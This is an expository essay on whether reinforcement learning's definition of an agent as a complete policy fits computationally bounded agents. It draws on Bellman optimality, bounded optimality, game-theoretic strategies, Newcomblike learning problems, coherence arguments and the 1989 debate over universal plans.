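# Complete policies and bounded agents: does reinforcement learning's definition of an agent fit agents with limited computation?

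## What a policy is and what it means for one to be complete

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can learn from rewards to act well over time. Researchers call the machine, or the part of it that makes the decisions, an agent. They usually describe an agent by its policy, a function that takes any situation the agent could be in and gives an action, or a probability for each action. A policy is complete if it covers every situation, including those the agent will never meet.

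Real agents are bounded, meaning that they have limited time, memory and computation. In a large world, none of them could work out or store an action for every situation. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the definition. Some take the complete policy to be a harmless description of behaviour. Others would replace it with plans that cover only part of the world. A third group still treats an agent as doing the best it can, but defines "best" to take account of the limits of its program, memory or deliberation.

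### The agent, the environment and the reward

Everything outside the agent is its environment, and the two interact in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns the next observation and a reward, which is a single number. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the agent observes the state itself. A state describes the situation in enough detail that, together with the action taken, it determines the probabilities of what comes next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a restriction on the description rather than on the world, so the state has to include anything in the past that still makes a difference to the future.

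As an example, consider an agent that starts in the bottom-left corner of a ten-by-ten grid and can move up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Reaching the top-right corner brings a reward of 1 and ends the walk, and all other steps bring 0. The state is the cell the agent occupies, so there are 100 states.

The agent's task is to maximise the expected discounted return,

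R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount rate) is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite: a reward of 1 at every step for ever comes to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. It also makes delay costly. With γ at 0.9, an agent one move from the goal can earn a return of 1, and an agent two moves away can earn 0.9. From the starting corner the goal is 18 moves off, and the best return is 0.9^17, about 0.167.

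### Policies over states

A deterministic policy for the grid is a table with 100 entries, one move for each cell. Each entry can take four values, so there are 4^100 such policies, about 1.6 × 10^60. Adding ten doors between cells, each open or shut, raises the number of states to 100 × 2^10, or 102,400, because the state has to include the position of every door. If the doors leave a shortest path from corner to corner free and no door moves, an agent that follows this path visits only 19 of those states. The rest are unreached states, meaning they never occur when the agent follows its policy from its actual starting point.

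Oddly, given this, the function over all states entered the subject as a way to save work. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, first took a policy to be a sequence of decisions, and remarked that comparing all possible sequences soon becomes impractical. In the open grid there are 4^18 sequences of 18 moves, about 69 billion. Bellman's solution was a rule that gives the present decision from the present state, since someone who knows what to do now never has to know the later decisions. Such a rule also helps when chance plays a part. If moves sometimes slip sideways, a list of 18 moves written in advance will probably miss the goal, whereas the table has a move for wherever the slip ends.

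None of this requires a policy to have an entry for a cell that no slip could lead to. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a policy as a prescription for behaviour in any state, but notes just before the definition that this is stronger than strictly necessary, since some states may be difficult to reach from where the agent starts.

### One best value for every state

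The demand for every state comes in with the definition of the best policy. The value of a state under a policy is the return an agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy from there. One policy is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high in every state. Two policies could easily fail to compare on this test, each being better somewhere. But when the numbers of states and actions are finite, there is always at least one policy that is at least as good as all the others in all states together. Writing V(s) for the value of state s under such a policy, the Bellman optimality equation is

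V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) × (r + γV(s′))

Here p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ with reward r. The sum runs over every next state and reward, and the maximum selects the action with the highest total. V appears on both sides, so the value of a cell depends on the values of its neighbours, which depend in turn on those of cells farther away. The equation therefore represents a system, with one equation and one unknown for each state. For a finite problem with γ below 1, the system has exactly one solution, which gives the best value for every state.

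In the open grid, the solution is 1 for a cell next to the goal, 0.9 for a cell two moves away, and so on, falling to 0.167 in the starting corner. To get a policy from these values, the agent compares its four moves in each cell by reward plus the discounted value of the next cell, and chooses the move with the highest total. This gives a best move in all 100 cells, whether or not the agent ever visits them.

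Optimality is a much stricter requirement than earning the best return from the start. In the grid, a deterministic policy earns the best return from the starting corner if it follows any one of the 48,620 shortest walks, whatever its entries for the cells off that walk. About 1.1 × 10^54 policies do this, but only about 10^25 of them have a best move in every cell, so roughly one in 10^29 counts as optimal. The requirement to cover every state goes back to Bellman, whose principle of optimality holds "whatever the initial state and initial decisions are".

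Good agents do not meet this standard. The textbook's example is TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program. It plays with exceptional skill, but according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, it may make very bad decisions in positions that never occur in games against experts, and possibly in a large fraction of all positions.

### When the agent cannot observe the state

Suppose the agent in the grid sees only which cell it is in, and not the doors. It moves right, a shut door stops it, and it is still in the same cell with the same observation. If its policy is a deterministic function of the current observation, it must make the same move again, so it pushes at the shut door forever. The only change is that the agent has now tried that door. To use this fact, a policy must take as input the history, meaning the full sequence of observations and actions so far.

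The policy could also pick moves at random, which would eventually get the agent away from the door. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that memoryless policies can do fairly well in many partially observable problems, and that random ones can do significantly better than deterministic ones. However, finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) draws the usual conclusion that an agent with partial observations needs memory or some other internal state.

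The history is always enough, because it includes everything the agent has observed and done. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that no simpler summary of the past is enough in the general case. It therefore defines a policy as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, so that the policy specifies behaviour "in any possible situation". The set of situations is now infinite, because there is no longest history. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) calls a policy optimal only if it attains the best value after all histories. These include histories in which the agent did something its policy never does, because a history records the agent's own actions. To be optimal, a policy that never turns left at the start must still specify the best way to continue after turning left.

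*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) calls a history realizable, for a given agent in a given environment, if its probability of occurring is above zero. Histories that are not realizable correspond to the unreached states of the grid.

### The agent function and the agent program

Abel and colleagues initially define an agent as a function from histories to actions, and they point out that this definition ignores every mechanism that might produce the behaviour. Other authors blur the distinction between an agent and a policy. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) acknowledges in a footnote that the two are arguably separate things, but then uses the words interchangeably.

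In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian distinguish the agent function from the agent program. The agent function is the mapping from what an agent has observed to what it does, regardless of what produces that mapping. The agent program is the code that produces an agent function when run on a particular machine. They model the machine as an interpreter that, at each time step, takes the program, the current memory contents and the latest observation, runs a finite number of instructions, and outputs new memory contents and an action.

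A step may well end before the program has reached a decision. The program then outputs a null action, which means the agent does nothing or perhaps repeats its last action. Suppose a program for the grid with doors needs three steps to search for a route. It outputs null after each of its first three observations and "right" after the fourth. The agent function has an output for every history, so it is complete, even though the program had not reached a decision in the first three steps.

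This sort of completeness is very easy to achieve. Even a crashed program has a complete agent function if its silence counts as the null action. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids such cases by leaving out agents that can stop responding. Using the null action this way also works only for functions of histories. In the example, the agent stood in one cell, facing the same doors, for four steps, and output null three times and a move once. No deterministic function of the cell and the doors can produce both outputs. To get a function of states, one would have to include the contents of the machine's memory in the state.

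Every program produces an agent function, but there are many agent functions that no program can produce. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible if some program on the given machine can produce it, with each output at the right time. Feasible functions are a much narrower class than computable functions, whose outputs only have to arrive eventually. Their example is a program that plays tournament chess on an ordinary computer and picks the best move by searching every line of play to the end. The designer intended a function that gives a move in good time in every position, but the program produces one that loses on time because the search does not account for the clock. Both functions are complete. Because of this gap, Russell and Subramanian propose judging programs instead of functions, by a standard they call bounded optimality.

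The same gap can appear without a deadline. *Agents and Environments*, from David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes an agent that buys toilet paper for a household. One of its rules is to stock up when the price falls below 90 per cent of the average over the last 20 days. A program that remembers 20 prices can follow this rule exactly. A program that keeps only a running estimate of the average is much easier to build, but it gives more weight to recent prices, so it produces a slightly different agent function.

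### Three claims in the word "complete"

Calling a policy complete may mean only that the system would do something in every state, or after every history. This is a claim about behaviour, and if doing nothing counts as an action, every machine satisfies it, including the lamp that *Agents and Environments* gives as an example of an agent.

A stronger claim is that the system has already computed or stored an action for every state. The table of 100 moves fits this description, but a program that works out each move on arriving in a cell does not, even if it makes the same moves. Such work is called decision-time computation, because the agent does it for the current situation, after that situation arises and before acting. Some cases fall in between. The rule "go right to the last column, then up" covers the whole open grid without listing any moves. An agent could also store the value of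 each move in each cell, 400 numbers in all, and then only have to compare four numbers when it acts. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes storing these values as caching the results of every one-step search. Whether such a system counts as having stored its policy depends on how much work it is allowed to leave for later, and I doubt there is a natural cutoff.

The last claim is that the agent or its designer chose every action by weighing it against alternatives. Storing an action for every state does not imply this, since one could fill in the table by rolling a four-sided die for each cell, without weighing any of the actions. Textbook accounts of rationality do seem to imply that the actions were weighed. In *Policies*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's book, a policy covers "all contingencies" and a rational agent should adopt the one with the highest expected utility.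 Read literally, that means choosing among whole policies, and a small fire-alarm example with two decisions already has 1,024 of them.

Formal definitions of a policy assume very little about how an agent chooses its actions. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) defines a policy as a mapping from histories to action probabilities, and notes that a designer typically specifies it through an algorithm that samples each action. The mapping is complete because it gives action probabilities for every history, even though the algorithm need not have stored or weighed anything for a history that has not occurred.

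People who argue about complete policies are therefore not always arguing about the same claim. A defender who compares a policy to a strategy in game theory, which also covers positions that play will never reach, needs only the claim about behaviour. The complaint that the table is too large is about storage. People who prefer partial policies, which give actions for only some states, mostly object to the claim about choice. They think a bounded agent has no reason to choose actions for states it does not expect to meet.

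## The view that a complete policy only describes behaviour

Defenders of the standard definition need a policy to be "complete" only in the weakest sense, meaning that the system would do something after every history. They start from the fact that any program run on a particular machine produces an agent function, even if no one writes it down.

A short program that multiplies whole numbers of up to eight digits has an answer for each of 10^16 pairs of numbers, although it stores none of the answers and will only ever compute a tiny fraction of them. We still say that it implements the whole function. In the same way, an agent that searches for a route only when it arrives in a cell has a complete policy. An agent that learns also has one. Experience may change what it does in a given cell, but its history determines what it has learned, so its behaviour as a function of its history does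 not change.

On this view, a complete policy requires no extra computation from the agent and does not imply that the agent stores plans. The view also allows a theorem about values to apply equally to a table, a neural network and a search program, because a policy's value depends only on which actions follow which histories.

This argument shows that a program determines an action even in states it never reaches, but not that a description of its behaviour should include those actions as well as the ones it actually takes. The best reasons for including them come from game theory, where a complete policy is called a strategy.

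### A reply that nobody ever makes

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market with one existing firm, the incumbent. If the new firm stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent can either fight, and both lose 1, or accommodate it, and both earn 1. The game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein describe a market with the same ranking of outcomes, in which a price war is the worst result for both firms.

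Let p be the probability that the incumbent would fight. Entering is then worth −p + (1 − p), or 1 − 2p, to the entrant. Staying out is worth 0, so it is sensible only if p is at least one half.

Suppose the entrant stays out of two markets, one where the incumbent would certainly fight and one where it would certainly accommodate. The two markets have identical records, and neither incumbent has ever had a decision to make. Yet the entrant was right to stay out of the first market and gave up a profit of 1 by staying out of the second. The markets differ only in how the incumbent would have responded to entry, and a description limited to actual behaviour leaves that out.

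The reply that the incumbent never makes also affects what counts as a solution of the game. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing its own strategy alone. In one equilibrium, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight any entry, which doesn't lower its payoff if nobody enters. In the other, the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates. Game theorists usually reject the first equilibrium, because an incumbent that faced an entrant would earn 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting. They use a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each strategy to be the best one from every point in the game, including points that are never reached. This is close to the reinforcement learning requirement that an optimal policy be best in every state.

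The entrant responds to its belief about the incumbent's reply rather than to the reply itself, and that belief can stay wrong indefinitely. Bonanno discusses self-confirming equilibria, in which nothing a player learns from playing the game leads her to change her conjecture about the others. An entrant that wrongly expects a fight stays out, so it never learns that the incumbent would have accommodated. But the belief can only be wrong if there is a fact about what the incumbent would have done. Someone who drops unreached states from the description of the incumbent can still report the entrant's belief, though they would have no such fact to check it against.

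### Moves after the player's own departures

The entrant's move prevents the incumbent from reaching its decision. A strategy must also cover decisions that the player's own earlier moves rule out, and the reason for this is much less obvious.

*A Course in Game Theory*, a textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, gives a small example. Player 1 first chooses A or B. B ends the game with payoffs (2, 1), where player 1's payoff is listed first. A passes the move to player 2, who chooses C or D. D ends the game with payoffs (0, 1), and C returns the move to player 1, who ends the game by choosing E, for (0, 0), or F, for (1, 2). If player 1 intends to choose B, she doesn't need to plan any later moves, but her strategy must still specify a choice between E and F, which she could face only if she chose A instead.

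In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argued that the conventional interpretation of a strategy does not match how game theorists use the concept, and that this mismatch often causes confusion. He discussed games in which players move more than once, games with randomised strategies, and games with limited memory. He endorsed the view that an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal.

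In the example, the choice between E and F represents what player 2 expects player 1 to do. If he expects E, he should choose D, which gives him 1 instead of 0. If he expects F, he should choose C, which gives him 2. Player 1 can use his expectation to predict what would follow A and compare it with B. But she hardly needs to in this game, because nothing that follows A could give her more than 1.

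*A Course in Game Theory* acknowledges that this interpretation has awkward consequences. Talking about choosing a strategy becomes odd, since players do not choose each other's beliefs. With more than two players, all the others must hold the same belief about what a player would do after departing from her plan. Any restriction on strategies also becomes a restriction on beliefs.

The textbook's chain-store game shows how strange those beliefs can be. A chain plays a version of the entry game in many cities, one after another, against one possible competitor in each. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the chain never fights. The chain's strategy must also cover histories in which it has fought many times, and even then the chain accommodates the next entrant. So a competitor who has watched the chain fight in city after city must expect it to accommodate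 entry in the next. Expecting another fight would be more reasonable, especially when many cities remain.

Modelling behaviour and plans separately can avoid some of this. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, treat what a player does at each point of the game as an external fact, and her plan as her beliefs about her own behaviour. Her behaviour can then differ from her plan, so the model can represent a player who does something she did not intend. The model still includes a complete description of her behaviour, but does not treat that description as her plan.

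Most reinforcement learning problems have no opponent whose beliefs need representing. The agent still has to compare the actions it takes with the ones it rejects, and the return from a rejected action depends on what the agent would do afterwards. An agent in the grid that judges a move left to be worse than a move right assumes something about how it would continue after moving left. So what a policy prescribes after a departure helps to justify the choice not to depart, and Rubinstein's interpretation carries over quite well. But the agent can often justify that choice with less than a full prescription. In the open grid, a move away from the goal adds two steps to even the best possible route, so the agent can reject it without deciding how it would continue.

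### When the environment responds to the policy

In the entry game, a policy for an unreached state matters because another player reasons about it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a broader class of problems called Newcomblike decision processes. In these, the next state and reward depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on the current state and action, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process.

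Their main example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car drives cautiously on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers don't know which to expect. This experiment may well favour caution, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if cautious cars become common, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them. The same cautious manoeuvre then makes the journey longer still and loses some of its safety benefit.

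The name comes from Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds a small sum. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expects the agent to leave the transparent one, and has otherwise left it empty. In the version Bell and colleagues use, the predictor knows the agent's policy and fills the box with probability p, where p is the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box. The full box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5, so the expected rewards are

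opaque box only: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

Whatever the policy, taking both boxes is better by 5. But the expected reward of the policy as a whole is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when p is 1. The best policy is always to take one box, for a reward of 10, while always taking both boxes earns 5.

The Bellman optimality equation fails here. The agent earns 10 under the best policy, but the action with the highest expected reward under that policy is to take both boxes, which would give 15. The agent could not get 15 by switching to that action, because switching would change the policy and leave the opaque box empty.

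Many learning algorithms would make the switch anyway. A value-based learner estimates the return from each action in each state and comes to favour the actions with the highest estimates. Bell and colleagues consider any such learner whose estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and which in the limit takes only the actions it rates highest. They prove that if the learner's policy converges, then in every state it visits infinitely often, each action the policy takes must be the best one given that policy. Philosophers call such a decision ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so a learner that converges gets half the reward it could have had.

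The learner may also fail to settle on any policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death, who can predict its policy, goes to the city where he expects to find it. If the agent goes to Damascus with probability p, its expected reward is 20p(1 − p). This is 0 when the agent always picks the same city and highest, at 5, when it picks each with equal probability, which is also the only ratifiable policy. An ε-greedy learner, which takes its top-rated action except for occasional random exploration, never picks the cities with equal probability, so it cannot converge if it keeps exploring.

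Softmax learners, which give each action a probability that rises with its estimated value, do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on an altered version of the problem in which the best policy is to go to Aleppo two times out of three. The learners reliably found this policy if their choices shifted towards the top-rated action slowly enough. The researchers also constructed a three-action problem in which even a softmax learner almost surely never converges. This problem has a ratifiable policy, as does every Newcomblike process whose rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner near that policy tends to move away from it.

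The convergence theorem covers only states that the learner visits infinitely often, which matters in the entry game. An incumbent could learn by facing a long series of possible entrants, each of whom enters with probability 1 − f, where f is the probability that the incumbent would fight. After entry, accommodating always earns 2 more than fighting. If entrants keep entering, the incumbent can only settle on accommodating, which earns it 1 from each of them. If f is 1 from the start and the incumbent never experiments, nobody enters, so it earns 2 every time and gets no experience that could change its estimates. The two incumbents differ only in their policy for the state after entry, which the one that earns more never visits.

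This is a good argument for including unreached states, and it holds even if the incumbent has stored nothing in advance. Other drivers can react to what a car would do without the car storing a table of replies. But the argument does not extend to every state. In the grid with doors, nobody is trying to predict what the agent would do in most of the 102,400 states, so its policy there affects no one. Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike, and they note that people generally rely on simplified models of how a self-driving car behaves.

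### The objection that the definition excludes nothing

A thermostat maps each temperature to "on" or "off", so it has a complete policy. A printed table of moves has one too. If having a policy makes something an agent, the word "agent" no longer identifies a distinct kind of thing.

Requiring the policy to be optimal for some reward does not help, because every policy meets this requirement. For any policy, we can define a reward that is 1 at each step as long as the agent has always followed the policy, and 0 forever after its first departure. The policy is optimal for this reward, and the same construction works for the thermostat.

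The natural reply is that a policy is meant to describe behaviour, not to test for agency. A list of positions over time similarly describes the motion of any object, whether a planet or a football. Once people have the description, they can ask separately whether the system pursues goals. *Agents and Devices*, by Laurent Orseau and co-authors, proposes one way to answer that question. It describes a device directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimises, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate from a system's behaviour which description fits better. On this approach, a system needs more than a policy to count as an agent.

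The reply works for the definition of a policy, but not for everything people infer from it. Alex Turner has objected to calling trained policies "agents", because the name suggests goal-directed behaviour before anyone has shown that training produced it. Someone who holds the descriptive view should agree, because if a complete policy only describes behaviour, having one cannot be evidence of a goal.

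### Inputs with no clear answer

A different objection is that there may be no fact about what a system would do in some situations. For example, a thermostat's switching rule implies that it would turn the heating off at 1,000 degrees, but at that temperature it would melt and no longer be a thermostat.

A defender can reply that an agent function belongs to a program on a specified machine, as in Russell and Subramanian's account. The specification leaves out melting, so the switching rule determines the output. This is fair, but it makes the complete policy a description of an idealised machine, which the physical device matches only under some conditions. Inputs that could arrive but never will are less of a problem. A chess program that takes a position as input has a move for any legal position someone sets up, however unlikely it is to come up in a game.

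Histories in which the agent departs from its own program are harder to deal with, and the opening argument does not cover them. A program determines an action for every sequence of observations, but a policy over histories needs an action for every sequence of observations and actions, including sequences with actions the program would never take. Running the program on its own never produces such a history.

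Suppose a program for the open grid counts its own moves instead of observing its cell. It goes right nine times and then up nine times. An experimenter overrides the first move and sends the agent up instead. If the program's memory still records a move to the right, the program goes right eight more times and then up nine times, and finishes one column short of the goal. If the experimenter also corrects the memory, the program goes right nine times and then up eight times, and reaches the goal. Both are reasonable answers to what the program does after a first move up.

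The gap is easy to close by adding a convention, for example that each observation includes the action that actually took place and that the program updates its counts from it. But the original program's code does not supply this convention, so completeness over histories requires a little more than the defence suggests.

### Hypothetical choices and observed behaviour

Even when a program's output is clear for every history, an observer sees only one of those histories. This matters for arguments that infer rationality from behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, roughly meaning that people will not be able to predict any choice that works against the agent's own preferences. Rohin Shah replied that one can interpret any behaviour as maximising some expected utility. Richard Ngo broadly agreed with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real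 world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

Ngo points out that the theorems behind Yudkowsky's argument concern preferences at a single moment. They cover an agent's choices between all pairs of lotteries over a set of outcomes, only one of which will occur. If the choices obey certain axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Most of the choices are hypothetical, and after one outcome has occurred, the agent's preferences among the others may change. The theorems therefore do not directly apply to behaviour over time.

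He considers two ways of extending coherence to behaviour over time. One treats outcomes as states of the world at an instant. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and a third $50 to return to San Francisco, although it could have stayed put for free at any point. Each payment implies that the agent values being in the next city at least $50 more than being in the one it is leaving. Together, the three payments imply that it values being in San Francisco more than being in San Francisco, which is a contradiction, so the agent is incoherent.

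The other way is to treat each outcome as an entire course of events. An agent that travels in circles may then simply prefer to do so, and no behaviour counts as incoherent.

The version with states seems more useful, but Ngo raises several problems for it. No coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. The version also rules out some reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, because the world in a given year may hold no record of who read the book earlier. And the traveller never returns to the same state, because it is older and has new memories. Its three choices were therefore between different sets of outcomes and need not conflict.

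Defenders of the descriptive view have a good reply to part of this objection, because hypothetical choices can be tested when the agent is software. An experimenter can save a program together with its memory, run many copies from the same point, and offer each copy a different choice. The copies' choices give evidence about preferences at a single moment that nobody could get from a person, and this evidence is about exactly what a complete policy describes.

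However, such tests would not settle whether the program is coherent. Even someone who knew its complete policy would have to decide which differences between outcomes count, because the policy does not specify this. Ngo suggested replacing formal coherence, as a way of predicting real behaviour, with Shah's more openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. He later wrote that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he still supported the broad argument. The need to decide which differences count does not depend much on the exact definitions, because any test of coherence has to treat some outcomes as the same.

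## The view that a complete policy is too large to compute or store

A complete policy can describe an agent without the agent having to store that policy in memory. In the late 1980s, some robotics researchers proposed storing complete policies in agents' memory. Others replied that no memory would be large enough, and the dispute later led to theorems about how large a complete policy has to be.

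### Plans that survive interference

A classical planning program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, and the agent then carries out that sequence. Marcel Schoppers thought this was a poor method for a world that things other than the agent can change. His example was the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a robot stacks blocks on a table. He added a baby who sometimes knocks the blocks down or moves them. If the baby takes a block that the sequence relies on, the remaining steps no longer reach the goal. A longer sequence would not help, because nobody knows beforehand which block the baby will take.

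In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers gave the planner a goal but no starting situation. The planner then cannot commit to one course of events, so it has to specify a reaction for each situation it anticipates. Schoppers called the result a universal plan. If a baby wrecks a tower of blocks, the plan covers the new situation. If the baby happens to put a block where it belongs, the agent carries on from there.

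In reinforcement learning terms, a universal plan is a deterministic policy over states. It has the same advantage over a fixed sequence of actions that the table of moves had in the grid when moves could slip sideways. The difference is that Schoppers wanted the agent itself to store the plan.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

Matthew Ginsberg attacked the idea in *Universal Planning*, published in *AI Magazine* in 1989. He accepted that some function from situations to actions describes what the agent is meant to do. He asked whether it was practical to give the agent an explicit description of that whole function, called a universal plan, rather than a method for working out each action when the agent needs it. He ignored the time it takes to prepare the plan and argued only from its size. He also required every entry in the plan to be an action the agent can take immediately, because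 any planning program would have a universal plan if "stop and think" counted.

Suppose the agent has n sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1. Ginsberg assumed that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. There are then 2^n situations. The agent also has a actions, and in each situation it can take any combination of them, which gives 2^a possibilities. The number of universal plans is therefore

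(2^a)^(2^n)

Now suppose the agent stores its plan as an electronic circuit of g gates, each with two inputs and one output. Two inputs have four possible combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 16 types of gate. The circuit has 2g gate inputs and a outputs that trigger actions. Each of these can take its signal from any of the n sensors or g gates. The number of circuits is therefore at most

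16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

Each circuit carries out at most one plan, so there must be at least as many circuits as plans if every plan is to have a circuit. In the simplest case there is one action, and the circuit decides only whether to take it. With a = 1, taking logarithms to base 2 gives the condition

4g + (2g + 1) × log₂(g + n) ≥ 2^n

Solving this for g gives the smallest number of gates that the count allows:

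| Sensors | Situations | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 20 million |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | about 10^16 |

Each extra sensor nearly doubles the number of gates. Letting the agent approximate its actions, say by moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, does not prevent this growth, because the table is already for a circuit that only has to decide whether to act.

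The figures hold for almost all plans, not only for a few unusually difficult ones. With 20 sensors, circuits of 15,000 gates can carry out at most one plan in 2^572,000. *The Shannon effect* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2025) gives the general result that almost all functions from binary inputs to a binary output need nearly as large a circuit as the hardest one.

Ginsberg conceded that a useful plan could be one of the rare small ones. For instance, if a sensor reported "you should take action 1 now", the circuit would have almost nothing to do, but then the sensor would be doing the planning. Ginsberg made this complaint about Nils Nilsson's universal plan for stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 9!, or 362,880, possible situations. Nilsson's plan used special sensors that reported how much of the word was already in place and which block to move first to uncover another.

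Ginsberg thought most planning problems would not have small universal plans, and that anyone who claimed otherwise had to argue for it. A chess player who sees how to capture the queen can assume the rest of the game will go well and leave it unplanned. But a universal plan has to cover every reply the opponent could make, good or bad, and two positions that differ by one square may need completely different moves.

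He also used Schoppers's own example, in which a baby moves the blocks, against him. Someone whose block has been moved twice will probably stop putting it back and try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The choice may depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is, so even in this simple case the right action depends on much more than the position of the blocks.

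### Structure, memory and Blockhead

David Chapman replied in the same issue with *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989). He and Philip Agre had built Pengi, a program that plays a video game without making plans, and Ginsberg had classed it as an approximate universal plan. Chapman pointed out that the count applies to any computation, whether or not its inputs are sensor readings and its outputs are actions. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because it would need a number of gates exponential in the number of pixels, and a company could not process its records. Computers can do these things because the functions involved are far from arbitrary. Many inputs never occur, and the system can treat large groups of the others alike.

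Chapman also replied that Pengi, unlike Ginsberg's universal plan, can act differently on the same sensor readings, because its visual system stores information from one moment to the next. Chapman cited work by John Tsotsos on visual search. Without memory or any restriction on the possible images, the search needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A small amount of memory reduces this to linear growth.

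Chapman took a day to write Blockhead, a program that solves a slightly harder version of the fruitcake problem, in which it copies any stack of blocks it sees. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45!, or about 10^56, ways. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them, and its control circuit has only 152 gates.

The circuit gets information about the scene only through a few markers, which are movable pointers to places in the image, and never receives a description of the whole scene. For each marker, the visual system reports whether it is over a block, the table or empty space, and which letter is on the block. It also reports whether two markers are in the same place. The circuit can move a marker a set distance, to the next object in some direction, to another marker's location, or to something with a given property, such as a block labelled "e".

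Blockhead starts by dropping a marker on any block. It walks the marker down to the table, steps it back up one block, then jumps it right until there is nothing to its right. The marker is now on the bottom block of the rightmost stack, which is the stack to copy. Blockhead drops a second marker on another block with the same letter and walks a third marker up from there to the top of that pile. If the second and third markers are in different places, something is on top of the block it needs, so Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again. When the block it needs is clear, Blockhead adds it to the copy and moves the first marker up one place. It stops when the first marker is over empty space.

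Blockhead does not need to distinguish most of the 10^56 arrangements, because it does not matter which blocks are in the way or what order they are in. Chapman concluded that the problem had looked hard only because planners and universal plans represent every block and every relation between blocks, including the irrelevant ones.

However, the 152 gates do not include the visual system, so they are not directly comparable with Ginsberg's figures. Chapman acknowledged that his visual system read the positions of the blocks from the simulation instead of processing real images. He argued that the marker operations could run efficiently on parallel hardware, and that there is evidence of similar operations in human vision. Ginsberg's complaint about Nilsson's sensors is weaker here, because reporting that a marker is over a block is very different from reporting which block to move next.

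Blockhead also does a lot of computation between block moves, because it has to move its markers up and down the piles. It does this at decision time, although it makes no plan and keeps no model of the world. Its success therefore supports Ginsberg's argument against storing a separate response for every arrangement, but it also shows that the alternative need not be a classical planner.

### Plans as caches

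*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans on different grounds, describing them as caches that store responses for whole classes of situations. They use more memory but reduce the average time the agent spends choosing an action. Schoppers thought that Ginsberg was arguing from one extreme of this trade-off. He disliked both extremes but defended using more memory.

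In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) later challenged the estimate of size as well, objecting that Ginsberg's count assumes independent sensors. In the blocks world, for example, a block cannot be clear and also have another block on top of it. He instead estimated size from w, the number of situations that can occur, and found that an average plan should grow in proportion to w/log w. This is still enormous, because in a blocks world with N blocks, w is roughly N^N, or about 10^74 for 45 blocks. But his actual universal plans grew only in proportion to N³, which is 91,125 for 45 blocks.

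Schoppers traced the difference to variables. A rule such as "if x has to move and y is on x, put y on the table" covers every pair of blocks, so the plan does not need a separate rule for each pair. His general estimate for plans with variables is

(w/log w)^k, where k = log p / log(p + (b − 1)v)

Here p is the number of conditions that must hold before an action is possible, v is the number of those conditions that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects each variable can stand for. If no condition introduces a variable, k is 1 and the plan is no smaller. With three conditions, one of which introduces a variable that can stand for 45 blocks, k is about 0.29, and a plan of size 10^20 shrinks to about 500,000.

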